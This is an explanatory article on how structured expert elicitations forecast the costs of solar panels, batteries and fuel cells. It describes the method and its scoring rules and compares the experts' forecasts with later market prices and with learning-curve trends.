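# How well expert elicitations have forecast technology costs and performance

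## What an expert elicitation is and how its forecasts are scored

An expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability distributions from specialists about an uncertain quantity. Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, trace the method to the 1960s and 1970s, when analysts used it for decisions about extreme events, such as whether to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. Energy researchers began using it in earnest around 2007. That year, the US National Research Council recommended that the Department of Energy use it to help choose which research to fund (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021, *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*). Over the following decade, groups in the United States and Europe asked specialists what solar panels, reactors, biofuels, batteries and wind turbines would cost,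 mostly in 2030 or 2050.

In one of the earliest of these studies, *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008) questioned 18 specialists in solar cells between April and September 2007. A single panel then sold for more than $4.50 per watt of peak output, and bulk buyers paid around $3.50. The researchers asked for the probability that some kind of panel would cost $1.20 per watt or less by 2030, and the probability that it would cost $0.30 or less, roughly the price at which they thought solar power could compete as a bulk source of low-carbon electricity. All 18 specialists gave the $1.20 target a probability of at least 70%, but only 7 thought $0.30 was more likely than not. The researchers concluded that solar power might have difficulty competing as a bulk source of electricity for the next 40 years.

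*Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports that by September 2026 panels cost $0.11 per watt in China and $0.30 in the United States. The 2007 forecast looks too pessimistic against these prices, but an expert who gave $0.30 a 40% chance did not call it impossible. The dollar's value has also changed since 2007, and the American price is almost three times the Chinese one. To judge the forecast, we need to know what the experts were asked and have a rule for scoring their answers.

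### The procedure

The organisers begin by choosing a panel. Curtright and colleagues recruited their 18 experts from a group of 58 people in industry, universities and national laboratories. Across the energy studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, panels ranged from 3 people (on solar) to 163 (on wind), with an average of 18. A small panel is less of a problem than a small survey sample because specialists in a narrow field read the same papers and know the same prototypes. They therefore tend to err in the same direction, and the gain in precision from adding experts shrinks quickly after the third or fourth. A varied panel is more useful than a large one, and the choice of experts can change the results.

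Next the organisers define the quantity precisely enough that everyone will be able to agree on its value once the forecast date arrives. Decision analysts call this the clarity test. "The cost of batteries" fails because it doesn't specify the type of battery, the year or whose estimate will be used. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ran a question that passes. It was about what the Mack Institute would estimate as the industry-wide average cost of lithium-ion batteries in 2019. The institute estimated $160.96 per kilowatt-hour, so the site could score the answers without dispute.

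Before asking for numbers, a good interviewer briefs the experts on common biases. Gambhir and colleagues single out three. Overconfidence means stating ranges so narrow that realized values fall outside them more often than the stated probabilities imply. Availability bias is reliance on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily, and anchoring is reluctance to move far from an initial figure. Any of these can make a range too narrow. *The Future Prospects of Energy Technologies*, the working-paper version of the review by Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, cites a large experiment with almanac questions that Capen published in 1976. About 68% of the true values fell outside the participants' ranges whatever probability Capen asked them to cover, so participants seem to have given ranges of about the same width each time, and that width was too narrow.

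Interviewers often ask for the extremes before the middle. An expert might first estimate the 10th percentile, which in the expert's view the actual cost has only a 10% chance of falling below, then the 90th percentile, which it has only a 10% chance of exceeding, and last the median, which it is equally likely to fall above or below. The interviewer then asks the expert to describe how the cost could fall outside the range. If the expert can do this easily, the range should be wider.

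The alternative is to fix a cost and ask how likely the technology is to reach it, as Curtright and colleagues did. The answers don't give a full distribution, but they do bound the median. For example, an expert who gives less than even odds to a price of $0.30 or less has a median forecast above $0.30. Of the studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, 46% asked only for percentiles, 36% only for probabilities and 18% for both. Percentile questions are more likely to produce overconfident answers, but fixed thresholds can anchor experts' estimates. Curtright and colleagues added the $1.20 target after their first respondents told them that $0.30 was "way too low".

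Most energy elicitations also set conditions for the forecasts, since their sponsors wanted to know what research money would buy. Harvard researchers asked experts to estimate solar costs under research budgets of $143 million, $409 million and $4.09 billion, in 2010 dollars. Curtright and colleagues used four policy scenarios, including one with ten times the research spending and one with ten times the deployment. Without conditions, an expert has to average implicitly over possible futures.

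Analysts must then decide what to do with 18 different answers. Granger Morgan, one of the three researchers on the 2007 solar study, argues that they should not combine the answers at all, because the disagreement is itself information. Others take a simple average, which Verdolini and colleagues report does quite well compared with more elaborate formulas. They can average either the percentiles or the probabilities. If one expert gives a 10th–90th percentile range of $20 to $30 and another gives $60 to $80, averaging the percentiles yields $40 to $55, a range that neither expert considers likely. Averaging the probabilities instead yields a range from the low twenties to the high seventies, with little probability in the middle. Averaging the percentiles can therefore hide the experts' disagreement and make the forecast look more precise than it is.

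These practices also apply outside energy. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence and steps to reduce bias, even in its quicker elicitation formats.

### Neighbouring methods

Researchers hand-pick the experts on an elicitation panel, whereas an opinion poll samples a population to estimate how many people hold a view. Because the panel doesn't represent a population, "7 of 18" is not an estimate of the share of solar scientists who were hopeful. It also doesn't mean there was a 39% probability that the price would fall so far.

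In a Delphi study the organisers collect individual judgements, show the participants a summary and ask again, for one or more further rounds. The distinction between Delphi and expert elicitation is loose. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public-health modellers, counts Delphi among the elicitation protocols. It also includes the Cooke protocol, which weights experts by their answers to questions whose true values the researcher knows, and the Sheffield framework, in which the group discusses its differences. Repeated feedback sets Delphi apart. Most of the energy studies questioned their experts separately, and their results still show the experts' disagreement.

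An engineering estimate divides a technology into parts, prices each part and adds up the prices. It shows which technical change would save the most money, but as Gambhir and colleagues point out, it cannot show how the price of each part will change. The analyst has to get that from another source, often an expert. In a model scenario, the modeller assumes a climate target and future costs, which may come from an elicitation. The computer then finds the cheapest mix of technologies that meets the target, but the scenario has no probability attached.

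In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for scientific research. Elicitation organises what specialists know when a decision cannot be delayed.

### Measures of cost and rules of thumb

Forecasts for power plants usually concern one of two quantities. One is the overnight capital cost, which is what a plant would cost per kilowatt if builders could finish it at once and pay no interest during construction. This measure makes plants comparable across countries and interest rates, but the interest it omits can be large. A builder who borrows the overnight cost in eight equal instalments, one at the end of each year, at 7% interest, owes 28% more than that cost on completion.

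The levelized cost of energy (LCOE) is the constant price per megawatt-hour at which a plant recovers all its costs over its life. With C_t for the spending in year t, E_t for the electricity produced and r for the yearly cost of finance,

LCOE = [sum of C_t / (1 + r)^t] / [sum of E_t / (1 + r)^t].

Ignoring running costs, a solar plant that costs $1,000 per kilowatt, produces 20% of its theoretical maximum and lasts 25 years has an LCOE of about $37 per megawatt-hour if finance costs 4% a year. At 8%, the same plant's LCOE is about $53. An expert who forecasts an LCOE is therefore forecasting interest rates and sunshine as well as technology, which is why Curtright and colleagues asked for the price per watt. Many of their specialists were unfamiliar with the capacity factor, the ratio of average to peak output, which any LCOE depends on.

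Anyone who wants a forecast without experts can continue the past trend. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from his study of aircraft manufacture, ties cost to experience:

c = c0 (X/X0)^(-b).

Here c0 is today's cost, X0 is cumulative production to date, c is the cost once cumulative production reaches X, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(-b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 - 2^(-b). A learning rate of 20% means b is about 0.32. At that rate, after ten doublings, cumulative production is about a thousand times its starting level and cost is about 11% of its starting level (0.8^10).

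The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. Gambhir and colleagues reproduce published estimates for solar power that range from 10% to 47%. After ten doublings, the cost would fall to 35% of its starting level at the lower rate and to 0.2% at the higher rate.

Moore's law in its general form needs only a calendar:

c = c0 e^(-mt),

where t is the number of years elapsed and m sets the yearly rate of decline. The two laws often give nearly the same forecast, for a reason that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, credit to Sahal. If cumulative production itself grows exponentially, at a rate g, then Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = bg. An industry with a 20% learning rate that doubles its cumulative production every two years cuts its costs by about 10.6% a year, and a forecaster could use either rule. They part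 when production speeds up or stalls. Wright's law then responds, but only for a forecaster who foresaw the change in production.

### Three scores

The error of the median is the natural logarithm of the median forecast divided by the realized value, ln(forecast/actual). A positive error means that the forecast was too high, which for costs means too pessimistic. Nagy and colleagues also score cost forecasts in logarithms, which suit costs because costs change by proportions. Forecasts of twice and half the true cost get errors of the same size, +0.69 and -0.69, whereas their percentage errors differ in size, at 100% and 50%. Logarithmic errors can also be compared between forecasts in dollars per watt and forecasts in dollars per kilowatt. Dividing the error by the number of years between the forecast and the date it was for shows roughly how far the forecaster misjudged the yearly rate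 of change.

Coverage is the share of realized values that fall inside the forecast ranges. It should be about 80% for 10th–90th percentile ranges and 90% for 5th–95th percentile ranges. Coverage is an unreliable measure of calibration when there are few forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten independent 10th–90th percentile ranges will see six or fewer outcomes fall inside them about one time in eight. Forecasts about energy technologies are seldom independent, since one policy or recession can affect them all. Forecasters can also achieve high coverage by giving very wide ranges, so a reader has to check the width too.

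The remaining test compares the experts' forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as Wright's or Moore's law. A large error may reflect a hard question, and the experts still added something if the rule did worse. A fair comparison uses a backtest, which applies the rule only to data available when the experts made their forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* applies all three tests to six technologies, using observed costs in 2019. The comparison with a rule is not always possible, because emerging technologies may have no data to measure a trend. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre in Italy, notes that experts are then often the only source.

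In a hypothetical example to illustrate the scores, a device costs $1,000 per kilowatt in 2010. A panel's median forecast for 2020 is $700, with a 10th–90th percentile range of $500 to $900. The actual cost in 2020 is $400. The cost had been falling at a rate of m = 0.07 before 2010, so Moore's law would have given a forecast of $497. Wright's law would have given $640, using a 20% learning rate and the two doublings of production that people in 2010 expected by 2020.

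| Forecast for 2020 | Value | Value divided by actual | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change since 2010 | $1,000 | 2.50 | +0.92 |
| Panel's median | $700 | 1.75 | +0.56 |
| Wright's law, two doublings | $640 | 1.60 | +0.47 |
| Moore's law | $497 | 1.24 | +0.22 |

The panel's median was 75% too high. The error of 0.56 over ten years means that cost fell about 5.6 percentage points a year faster than the panel expected. The actual cost was below the panel's range, so the forecast counts as a miss for coverage. The panel's forecast was more accurate than assuming no change but less accurate than both trend rules. If production had doubled four times, a forecaster who knew this in advance would have got $410 from Wright's law, which is almost exactly right. Testing Wright's law with actual production gives it an unfair advantage, because the experts could not see that figure when they made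 their forecasts.

### What makes scoring hard

The first correction is for inflation, which is simple to adjust for but often forgotten. US consumer prices rose by about half between 2007 and 2024. Comparing a forecast in 2007 dollars with an outcome in 2024 dollars therefore makes the forecast look too low by about 0.4 in logarithms, which hides pessimism. Small errors of this kind occur even between consecutive years. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reported a rise from $43 the year before, but the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025*, on which it was reporting, gave the figure as unchanged. The agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) had stated costs in 2024 dollars, so a change of dollar year probably accounts for the whole difference.

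Cost forecasts are also hard to score because manufacturers publish their prices but keep their costs private. Most records of "cost" are therefore records of price, which also rises with shortages and falls with gluts. Curtright and colleagues observed in 2008 that solar panel prices had stopped falling as expected over the preceding decade, and suggested scarce silicon and high demand as one explanation. By 2026, some prices in the solar supply chain were below cost. *Daqo New Energy narrows Q2 losses, resumes sales below cost* (Norman, 2026) describes a maker of polysilicon, the raw material of most panels, selling at a loss. *Weak demand sends Chinese solar wafer prices below production costs* (Casey, 2026) reports the same problem for wafers, the next step in the supply chain. If prices were inflated when the experts made their forecasts and depressed when the forecasts were scored,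 the fall in price overstates the fall in cost, and the experts look somewhat less accurate than they were.

The country used for comparison matters almost as much. American buyers paid $0.30 in 2026, which matches the median for panels assembled in the United States in Casey's *‘Wait-and-see’ approach driving stability in US module prices, according to Anza*. The Chinese price is far below the 2007 target, while the American price, before any correction for inflation, only just meets it. Differences in LCOE between countries come largely from costs outside the factory. SolarQuarter (2026) gives IRENA's figure for solar power in China as $36 per megawatt-hour and attributes higher costs in Germany and the United States to finance, permits and grid connections. PV Tech reported a figure of $65 for Germany. If an expert panel forecast $50 without naming a country, its forecast could be scored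 as too high against the Chinese figure or too low against the German one.

A conditional forecast can't be scored directly if its condition is never met. If an expert forecasts a cost for a $4.09 billion research budget and no government spends the money, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. The scorer can only pick the scenario closest to what governments did, and two scorers may pick differently. Costs can also depend on conditions that the organisers never mentioned. Gambhir and colleagues found that energy elicitations mostly varied research funding and neglected deployment, although Wright's law links falling costs to deployment. When subsidies then multiply the market, an expert who understood the technology well may still miss the cost by a wide margin, and the forecast has still failed for a user who needed the cost.

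Finally, most of the target years are still in the future. To score a forecast for 2030 early, a scorer can assume that the expert expected cost to fall by the same percentage every year. A median of $490 in 2030, starting from $1,000 in 2010, then becomes $700 in 2020. This assumption is unfair to anyone who expected a late breakthrough, and it doesn't show how wide the range should have been at the halfway point. Threshold questions can sometimes be scored early without it, but their wording has to be precise. The summary of the 2007 solar study refers to reaching $0.30 "by 2030", while its description of the method refers to prices "in 2030". Under the first wording, the outcome is already known because Chinese prices have reached $0.30. Under the second, the 11 experts who gave $0.30 no better than even odds could still be right, and their forecasts can't be scored until 2030.

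## Solar panels: elicited costs and what happened

Between 2007 and 2011, research groups in the United States and Europe ran five elicitations on the future cost of solar power. Nearly all the experts expected solar power to become much cheaper by 2030. By about 2013, its cost had already fallen to the typical forecast for 2030, and it has kept falling since.

### The forecasts

Besides answering questions about the two price thresholds, 14 of the 18 specialists Curtright and colleagues surveyed in 2007 gave a best estimate, a highest value and a lowest value for the price and efficiency of particular kinds of panel in 2030, under each of the four policy scenarios. Six did so for crystalline silicon, the material of most panels then and now. Their best estimates ran from $0.60 to $2.00 per watt. The lowest price any of them thought possible was $0.20, and the highest was $2.60. The researchers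 had asked for absolute limits, but they treated each range as roughly a 95% interval to allow for overconfidence.

In *Advanced solar R&D*, Baker, Chon and Keisler (2009) asked three American academics for the probability that new kinds of solar cell would reach particular values of manufacturing cost per square metre, efficiency and lifetime by 2050, if the US government spent $25 million or $140 million a year on the research. They questioned nobody from industry.

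The Harvard study, reported in *Transforming U.S. Energy Innovation* (Anadon, Bunn and colleagues, 2011), covered seven areas of energy technology. For solar, it surveyed 11 experts online in 2010, six of them from companies. They gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the parts of a solar plant's cost in 2030, including the modules (the panels themselves), inverters and installation. The middle research budget, $409 million a year, was the average of the experts' recommendations. At least four of the 11 had also taken part in the 2007 study, so the two groups of experts are not independent.

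Researchers at the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei in Milan interviewed 16 European experts in person in 2011, usually for more than three hours each. They asked the experts directly for the levelized cost of solar power in 2030 under annual European research budgets of $171 million, $257 million and $342 million.

These answers are in different units. In *Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*, Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2015) converted the Massachusetts, Harvard and Milan forecasts to a levelized cost in 2030. They used the assumptions that the Milan experts had accepted, including a plant that produces 12% of its theoretical maximum and a 10% yearly cost of finance. Because the Massachusetts answers were for 2050, they also assumed that costs would fall by 3% a year between 2030 and 2050, which makes the 2030 cost 1.8 times the 2050 cost. The converted Massachusetts figures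 therefore depend on this assumption as well as on the three academics' answers.

With each expert panel weighted equally, the combined median was about $0.17 per kilowatt-hour at the low research budgets. It fell by about 20% with each step up in budget, to roughly $0.14 and then $0.11.

The experts disagreed widely. *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions*, by Anadon, Liu and colleagues, pooled 310 estimates from 66 experts in all five elicitations. The median forecasts ran from $0.03 to $1.02 per kilowatt-hour. The span between an expert's 10th and 90th percentiles averaged 89% of the median. A range that wide, centered on $0.17, would run from about $0.09 to $0.25. In the Harvard study, many of the experts' distributions barely overlapped, so two experts whose distributions differed that much could not both be right.

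### One price forecast, worked through

The silicon forecasts from 2007 are the easiest to check because they are for a module price, not a levelized cost. Curtright and colleagues report the lowest and highest of the best estimates, $0.60 and $2.00, but not the median. The geometric midpoint, $1.10, can stand in for a central forecast, although it mixes the four policy scenarios.

If the experts were thinking in 2007 dollars, the central forecast is $1.66 in 2024 dollars after adjusting for 51% inflation. The best estimates run from $0.91 to $3.03, and the full range from $0.30 to $3.93.

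The realized price for early 2012 below comes from IRENA's *Cost Analysis of Solar Photovoltaics*, and the one for 2013 comes from Baker and colleagues. The American price for 2024 comes from *Residential PV*, a set of cost data from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). Fazal reported the prices for 2026.

| Date and market | Price per watt at the time | Price in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
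| 2007, bulk purchases | $3.50 | $5.30 |
| Early 2012, thin-film panels | $0.84–0.93 | $1.15–1.27 |
| 2013, panels made in China | $0.75 | $1.01 |
| 2024, United States | $0.39 | $0.39 |
| September 2026, United States | $0.30 | $0.28 |
| September 2026, China | $0.11 | $0.10 |

Market prices fell below the central forecast of $1.66 in about 2012, some 18 years early. By 2013, the price of Chinese panels was close to the most optimistic best estimate. The American price fell below $0.30, the bottom of the range, between 2024 and 2026. The Chinese price is now a third of that lower limit.

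Four years before its target date, the central forecast is 5.9 times the American price and about 16 times the Chinese one. The logarithmic errors are +1.8 and +2.8. The American price is only just outside the forecast range, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the range is so wide. It combines the extremes of six experts under four policies, and its top is 13 times its bottom.

Correcting for inflation also changes the verdict on the $0.30 threshold, which is $0.45 in 2024 dollars. The American price was already below that in 2024. At most two of the 18 specialists had given any single technology a better than even chance of reaching $0.30 by 2030. One specialist had said that $1.20 would be easy but "under a buck is going to be hard". The researchers thought prices below $1 would probably require a new class of device, but ordinary silicon reached them.

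### The cost of electricity

Forecasts of levelized cost were also too high, but the size of the error is harder to determine. IRENA's global average for 2025 was $44 per megawatt-hour, or about $0.030 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 dollars. The combined median forecast of $0.17 was 5.7 times that. Only one of the 310 pooled estimates was that low.

This comparison is unfair to the experts, because most new solar plants are in sunnier places than the forecasts assumed. Germany is a better test, since its sunshine is close to the 12% assumption. According to *LCOE Renewable Energy technologies*, a report from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, new German plants produced electricity for €0.078 to €0.142 per kilowatt-hour in the third quarter of 2013, or about $0.10 to $0.18 in 2010 dollars. Most of that range is below the combined median for 2030, and the cheapest plants were already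 below the $0.11 that the panels expected from the highest research budgets.

PV Tech reported a German cost of $65 per megawatt-hour for 2025, or $0.044 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 dollars. The median forecast was 3.9 times that. Some of the error comes from the cost of finance, which the forecasters assumed would be 10% over 20 years. If a German developer actually pays 5% over 25 years, applying the forecasters' terms would raise the cost of the same plant by up to two thirds, to about $0.073. The median forecast would still be more than twice that cost, which would still lie below a typical expert's range.

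Solar costs also fell early in the United States. NREL (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) estimated the cost of electricity from large US solar plants at about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour in 2020.

### Efficiency

The 2007 specialists did much better on efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. Their best estimates for silicon in 2030 ranged from 14% to 25%, with outer limits of 13% and 30%. NLR gives 21% for panels on the American market in 2024 and uses an industry roadmap's projection of 24% for 2030. Both figures are within the range of best estimates. The geometric midpoint of that range, 18.7%, is too low by a factor of 1.12 compared with the 2024 figure, or 1.28 if the roadmap is right.

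The experts forecast efficiency better than price, but the raw errors exaggerate the difference because efficiency changes much less than price. A typical silicon panel had an efficiency of about 14% in 2007, so even a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.5 in 2024. A fairer comparison divides the logarithmic error by the total logarithmic change. By this measure, the experts missed 28% of the improvement in efficiency up to 2024 and 60% of the fall in the American price up to 2026. If efficiency reaches 24% in 2030, they will have missed 46% of its improvement.

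The 2007 specialists' success in forecasting efficiency did little to improve their price forecasts. A panel's price per watt is its price per square metre divided by its output per square metre. Between 2007 and 2026, the American price per watt fell by a factor of about 19. The rise in efficiency from 14% to 21% accounts for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 12.6 came from a lower price per square metre, which depends more on manufacturing than on the physics of the cell. Many of the specialists worked in university and government laboratories and knew the physics better than the manufacturing.

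The specialists also forecast the efficiency of organic cells and of several designs that existed mainly as ideas, but these forecasts can't be checked in this way because the technologies never reached a mass market. Stacking two light-absorbing materials in a tandem cell could still raise efficiency a good deal. Andreas Bett, the director of Fraunhofer ISE, says in pv magazine's *Solar module efficiency could exceed 35% by 2050* (2026) that tandem modules may pass 35% by 2050.

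### Why prices fell so far

Subsidies created much of the early market. In 2000, Europe and the United States had similar amounts of solar power. Anadon and colleagues point out that by 2012, after years of heavier subsidy, Europe had more than ten times as much. Japan and China then introduced large programmes of their own. Growing sales paid for larger factories, which could make each panel more cheaply. Columbia Business School attributes the 80% fall in solar prices over the past decade mainly to economies of scale and better module efficiency.

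A silicon shortage helped push panel prices up between 2004 and 2008. Prices then fell by a factor of about four by 2012, partly because the shortage ended and partly because manufacturers had built too many factories. *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* shows that in parts of 2012 and 2013, panels sold for well below the price manufacturers needed to cover their costs and earn a normal return. The cycle repeated during and after the pandemic. pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* links the steep fall in panel prices after 2022 to a collapse in the price of polysilicon.

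The elicitations mostly varied research budgets. No group made the price of silicon a condition, and only two specified deployment. Curtright and colleagues included a scenario with ten times the deployment, and Near Zero, a non-profit organisation, asked 21 experts about module prices in 2011 under ordinary research spending.

According to Near Zero's *Solar power prices to continue falling through 2025, experts say* (2012), the world could pay for a large expansion of solar power up to 2025 while spending less each year than it already was, if prices fell as the experts expected. If prices stayed where they were, the same expansion would cost at least 50% more.

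The 2007 specialists correctly identified what would lower prices most. For most kinds of panel, more of them chose a tenfold increase in deployment than a tenfold increase in research. The researchers still advised governments to be careful about large subsidies for existing panels. They estimated that ten times the deployment would cost American society around $14 billion a year, roughly ten times the cost of the extra research. The later fall in prices doesn't by itself refute this advice, since a full judgment would have to count the high cost of the subsidies.

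Falling prices also seem to have had little effect on the forecasts while the elicitations were under way. Panel prices dropped sharply between 2007 and 2011, but Anadon and colleagues found no consistent relation between the year in which an expert answered and the expert's median forecast. This evidence is weak because there were only five elicitations, each using different methods, but it is consistent with experts having treated the drop as temporary.

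### Learning rate or deployment

The experts may have made these errors because they expected too few doublings of cumulative production, which drive cost declines under Wright's law. A common alternative explanation is that they underestimated learning.

The central forecast for silicon was that the price would fall from $3.50 in 2007 to $1.10 in 2030. At a learning rate of 20%, the conventional figure for solar modules, cumulative production would have to double 5.2 times, to about 36 times its 2007 level. The world had roughly 9 gigawatts of solar panels at the end of 2007 and has around 3,000 gigawatts in 2026, which is 8.4 doublings. An expert could therefore have arrived at $1.10 by using the right learning rate but expecting far too small a market, or by foreseeing the market correctly but assuming a learning rate of only 13%.

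Curtright and colleagues report that many of the experts seemed to assume from the start that support for deployment would grow by even more than a factor of ten, which helps to choose between these readings. The world installed about 2.5 gigawatts in 2007. If it had installed ten times that amount every year until 2030, cumulative production would have doubled about six times, and the central forecast would imply a learning rate of 17% to 18%, which is well inside the range of published estimates.

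The experts had some reason to expect slower learning. Solar capacity had grown nearly tenfold during the decade in which prices stalled, which would have halved the price at a 20% learning rate. Curtright and colleagues thought the industry might be moving to a lower rate as it matured, but the silicon shortage turned out to explain the stall better.

If the experts had a 20% learning rate in mind, the production that followed would have lowered the price to $0.82 in 2024 dollars, half the central forecast of $1.66. Underestimated deployment would then account for a factor of 2.0 in the error, leaving a factor of 2.9 between $0.82 and the American price of $0.28.

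Much of this remainder may be due to the starting price. Cumulative capacity grew roughly sixfold between 2008 and 2012, which would have cut prices by a factor of 1.8 at a 20% learning rate, but prices fell by a factor of four. The extra factor of 2.2 reflects the end of the silicon shortage, the glut that followed, and any learning faster than 20%. If that entire factor was a one-off correction, the learning rate since 2007 is about 23% with the American price and 31% with the Chinese one. Tariffs raise the American price and sales below cost lower the Chinese price, so the underlying rate probably lies between the two. *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* also found that production costs fell faster than a 20% learning rate would imply.

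The experts therefore probably underestimated learning, but measured against American prices, this error was smaller than missing the growth of the market or the end of the silicon shortage. The relative sizes of these errors are uncertain because they depend on an assumed learning rate. An expert who knew that the 2007 price was inflated and still forecast $1.10 must have expected very slow learning afterwards. The researchers could have resolved this uncertainty by asking each expert how many panels the world would have made by 2030.

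## Batteries, fuel cells and electrolysers: elicited costs and what happened

Between about 2010 and 2018, several research groups asked experts what batteries, fuel cells and electrolysers would cost. An electrolyser uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and a fuel cell turns hydrogen back into electricity. The experts expected all three to become cheaper. Battery costs fell much faster than the experts forecast, but most electrolyser projects still cost more than forecast, and there has never been a large market for fuel cells.

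### Battery forecasts

The battery elicitations were about packs, which combine the cells with their casing, cooling and control electronics. In *Battery technology for electric and hybrid vehicles*, Baker, Chon and Keisler (2010) asked American specialists how likely packs were to reach certain costs by 2050. If the US government spent $150 million a year on research, the experts on average gave a 66% chance of a cost below $200 per kilowatt-hour and a 20% chance of $90 or less. That budget was about two and a half times annual US spending on all energy storage research between 2002 and 2010.

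Catenacci, Verdolini and colleagues (2012), in *Going Electric*, interviewed 14 experts in person, nearly all of them European. Each gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for battery costs in 2030, then the probability that the cost would fall below certain thresholds. About 28% of these probabilities contradicted the same expert's percentiles, so the researchers let the experts revise their answers. Assuming public research funding stayed at its current level, the central estimate for an electric car's battery was $408 per kilowatt-hour. Half the experts gave a figure between $200 and $400, and one gave $750.

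The International Energy Agency estimated that such a battery cost about $500 in early 2012, down from $750 a year earlier. If the agency was right, the experts expected the cost to fall by only 18% over the next 18 years.

The third group, Few, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), interviewed 11 British experts, two of whom also co-wrote the study, between October 2015 and May 2016 for *Prospective improvements in cost and cycle life of off-grid lithium-ion battery packs*. They asked about a 15-kilowatt-hour pack for storing electricity in places without a grid connection. The experts spent the first hour reading about past costs and market growth, and the second giving estimates. Their median forecasts, if research funding stayed unchanged, were $275 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and $180 in 2030.

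### When prices passed the forecasts

In early 2015, Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson of the Stockholm Environment Institute published an analysis of 85 sources on the cost of car batteries. According to RenewEconomy's *Battery costs drop to key level*, they found that packs already cost around $410 across the industry, and around $300 at leading manufacturers such as Nissan and Tesla. The article's writers had previously expected the industry to reach $410 in 2018. Costs had therefore reached the European panel's forecast for 2030 about 16 years early.

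The Mack Institute's estimate for 2019, which was used to resolve the Good Judgment Open question, was $161. This was below the British panel's median for 2030, and even below $165, the lowest median any of its members had given for 2020. In December 2025, BloombergNEF's annual battery price survey reported an average of $108, and $70 for stationary storage.

The table adjusts each forecast for inflation, assuming that the experts meant dollars of the year they answered or the year the study appeared.

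| Forecast per kilowatt-hour | In 2025 dollars | Average price fell below it |
|---|---|---|
| Catenacci and colleagues: $408 in 2030 | $570 | About 2014 |
| Baker, Chon and Keisler: 66% chance of under $200 by 2050 | $295 | By 2019 |
| Few and colleagues: $180 in 2030 | $240 | By 2019 |
| Baker, Chon and Keisler: 20% chance of $90 or less by 2050 | $133 | By 2025 |

The European forecast is 5.3 times the 2025 price and the British one 2.2 times. The American experts thought the $200 target more likely than not to be met. They were right, but the price reached it about 30 years before their deadline.

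The comparison is somewhat unfair to the British experts, because small packs cost more per kilowatt-hour. Few and colleagues cite an engineering study that put the 2011 cost per kilowatt-hour at $587 for a 69-kilowatt-hour pack and $1,327 for a 12-kilowatt-hour one. If a 15-kilowatt-hour pack cost 1.8 times the industry average in 2019, the panel's forecast for 2020 was about right. Their 2030 forecast of $240 would still be too high, because applying the same multiple to the 2025 price gives $194.

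### What the battery experts missed

The British experts disagreed partly about current costs. Tesla was selling a home battery for $350 per kilowatt-hour, and many of the academics took this as the current cost. Four of the five industry experts and one academic thought Tesla was selling below cost to win customers. The academics also gave lower forecasts, which proved more accurate. They may have been right for a poor reason, since a price set below cost is a bad measure of current cost, even though this one better indicated where prices were going.

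The experts forecast chemistry more accurately than price. None of the British experts expected a significantly new chemistry on the market by 2020, and 8 of the 11 expected cathodes in 2030 to be similar to those of 2016 unless research funding rose. Several suggested that cobalt-free cells, such as lithium iron phosphate cells, could be cheaper. The European experts were less sure that lithium-ion would be enough. Each had 100 chips to divide among technologies, and on average they put only 29 on lithium-ion and spread the rest over alternatives such as lithium-air and nickel-metal hydride.

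Like the solar specialists, some of these experts foresaw why prices would fall but not by how much. The most pessimistic Europeans argued that research money would do little, and that costs would fall only if manufacturing yields improved and firms worked to turn research into products. In the British study, a tenfold increase in public research funding lowered the median forecast for 2030 by only 22%. *Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) notes that many cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too high.

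Few and colleagues also asked about cycle life, the number of times a battery can be charged and discharged before it wears out. For batteries that use 80% of their capacity in each cycle, the median forecasts were 3,500 cycles for 2020 and 4,500 for 2030. Individual experts' medians ranged from 1,500 to 15,000. These forecasts are hard to score because cycle life varies widely between designs. One manufacturer had already reported more than 20,000 cycles for cells with a lithium titanate anode, which are expensive and store less energy for their weight. To produce forecasts that are easier to score, a future study would need to specify the chemistry and the test.

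### Fuel cells

In 2017, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 64 specialists in two kinds of fuel cell, one for vehicles and one mainly for buildings and power plants. Each expert gave a best guess and a 95% range (Whiston, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019, *How Fuel Cells Could Impact Vehicles, Buildings & Utilities*). Carnegie Mellon's *Fuel Cell Electric Vehicles* reports the median forecasts for vehicles.

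| Year | Cost per kilowatt, 2017 dollars | Hours of driving before power falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $62 | 4,500 |
| 2035 | $46 | 6,000 |
| 2050 | $30 | 7,500 |

The US government's targets were $30 and 8,000 hours. About half of the experts thought the industry would meet each target by 2050.

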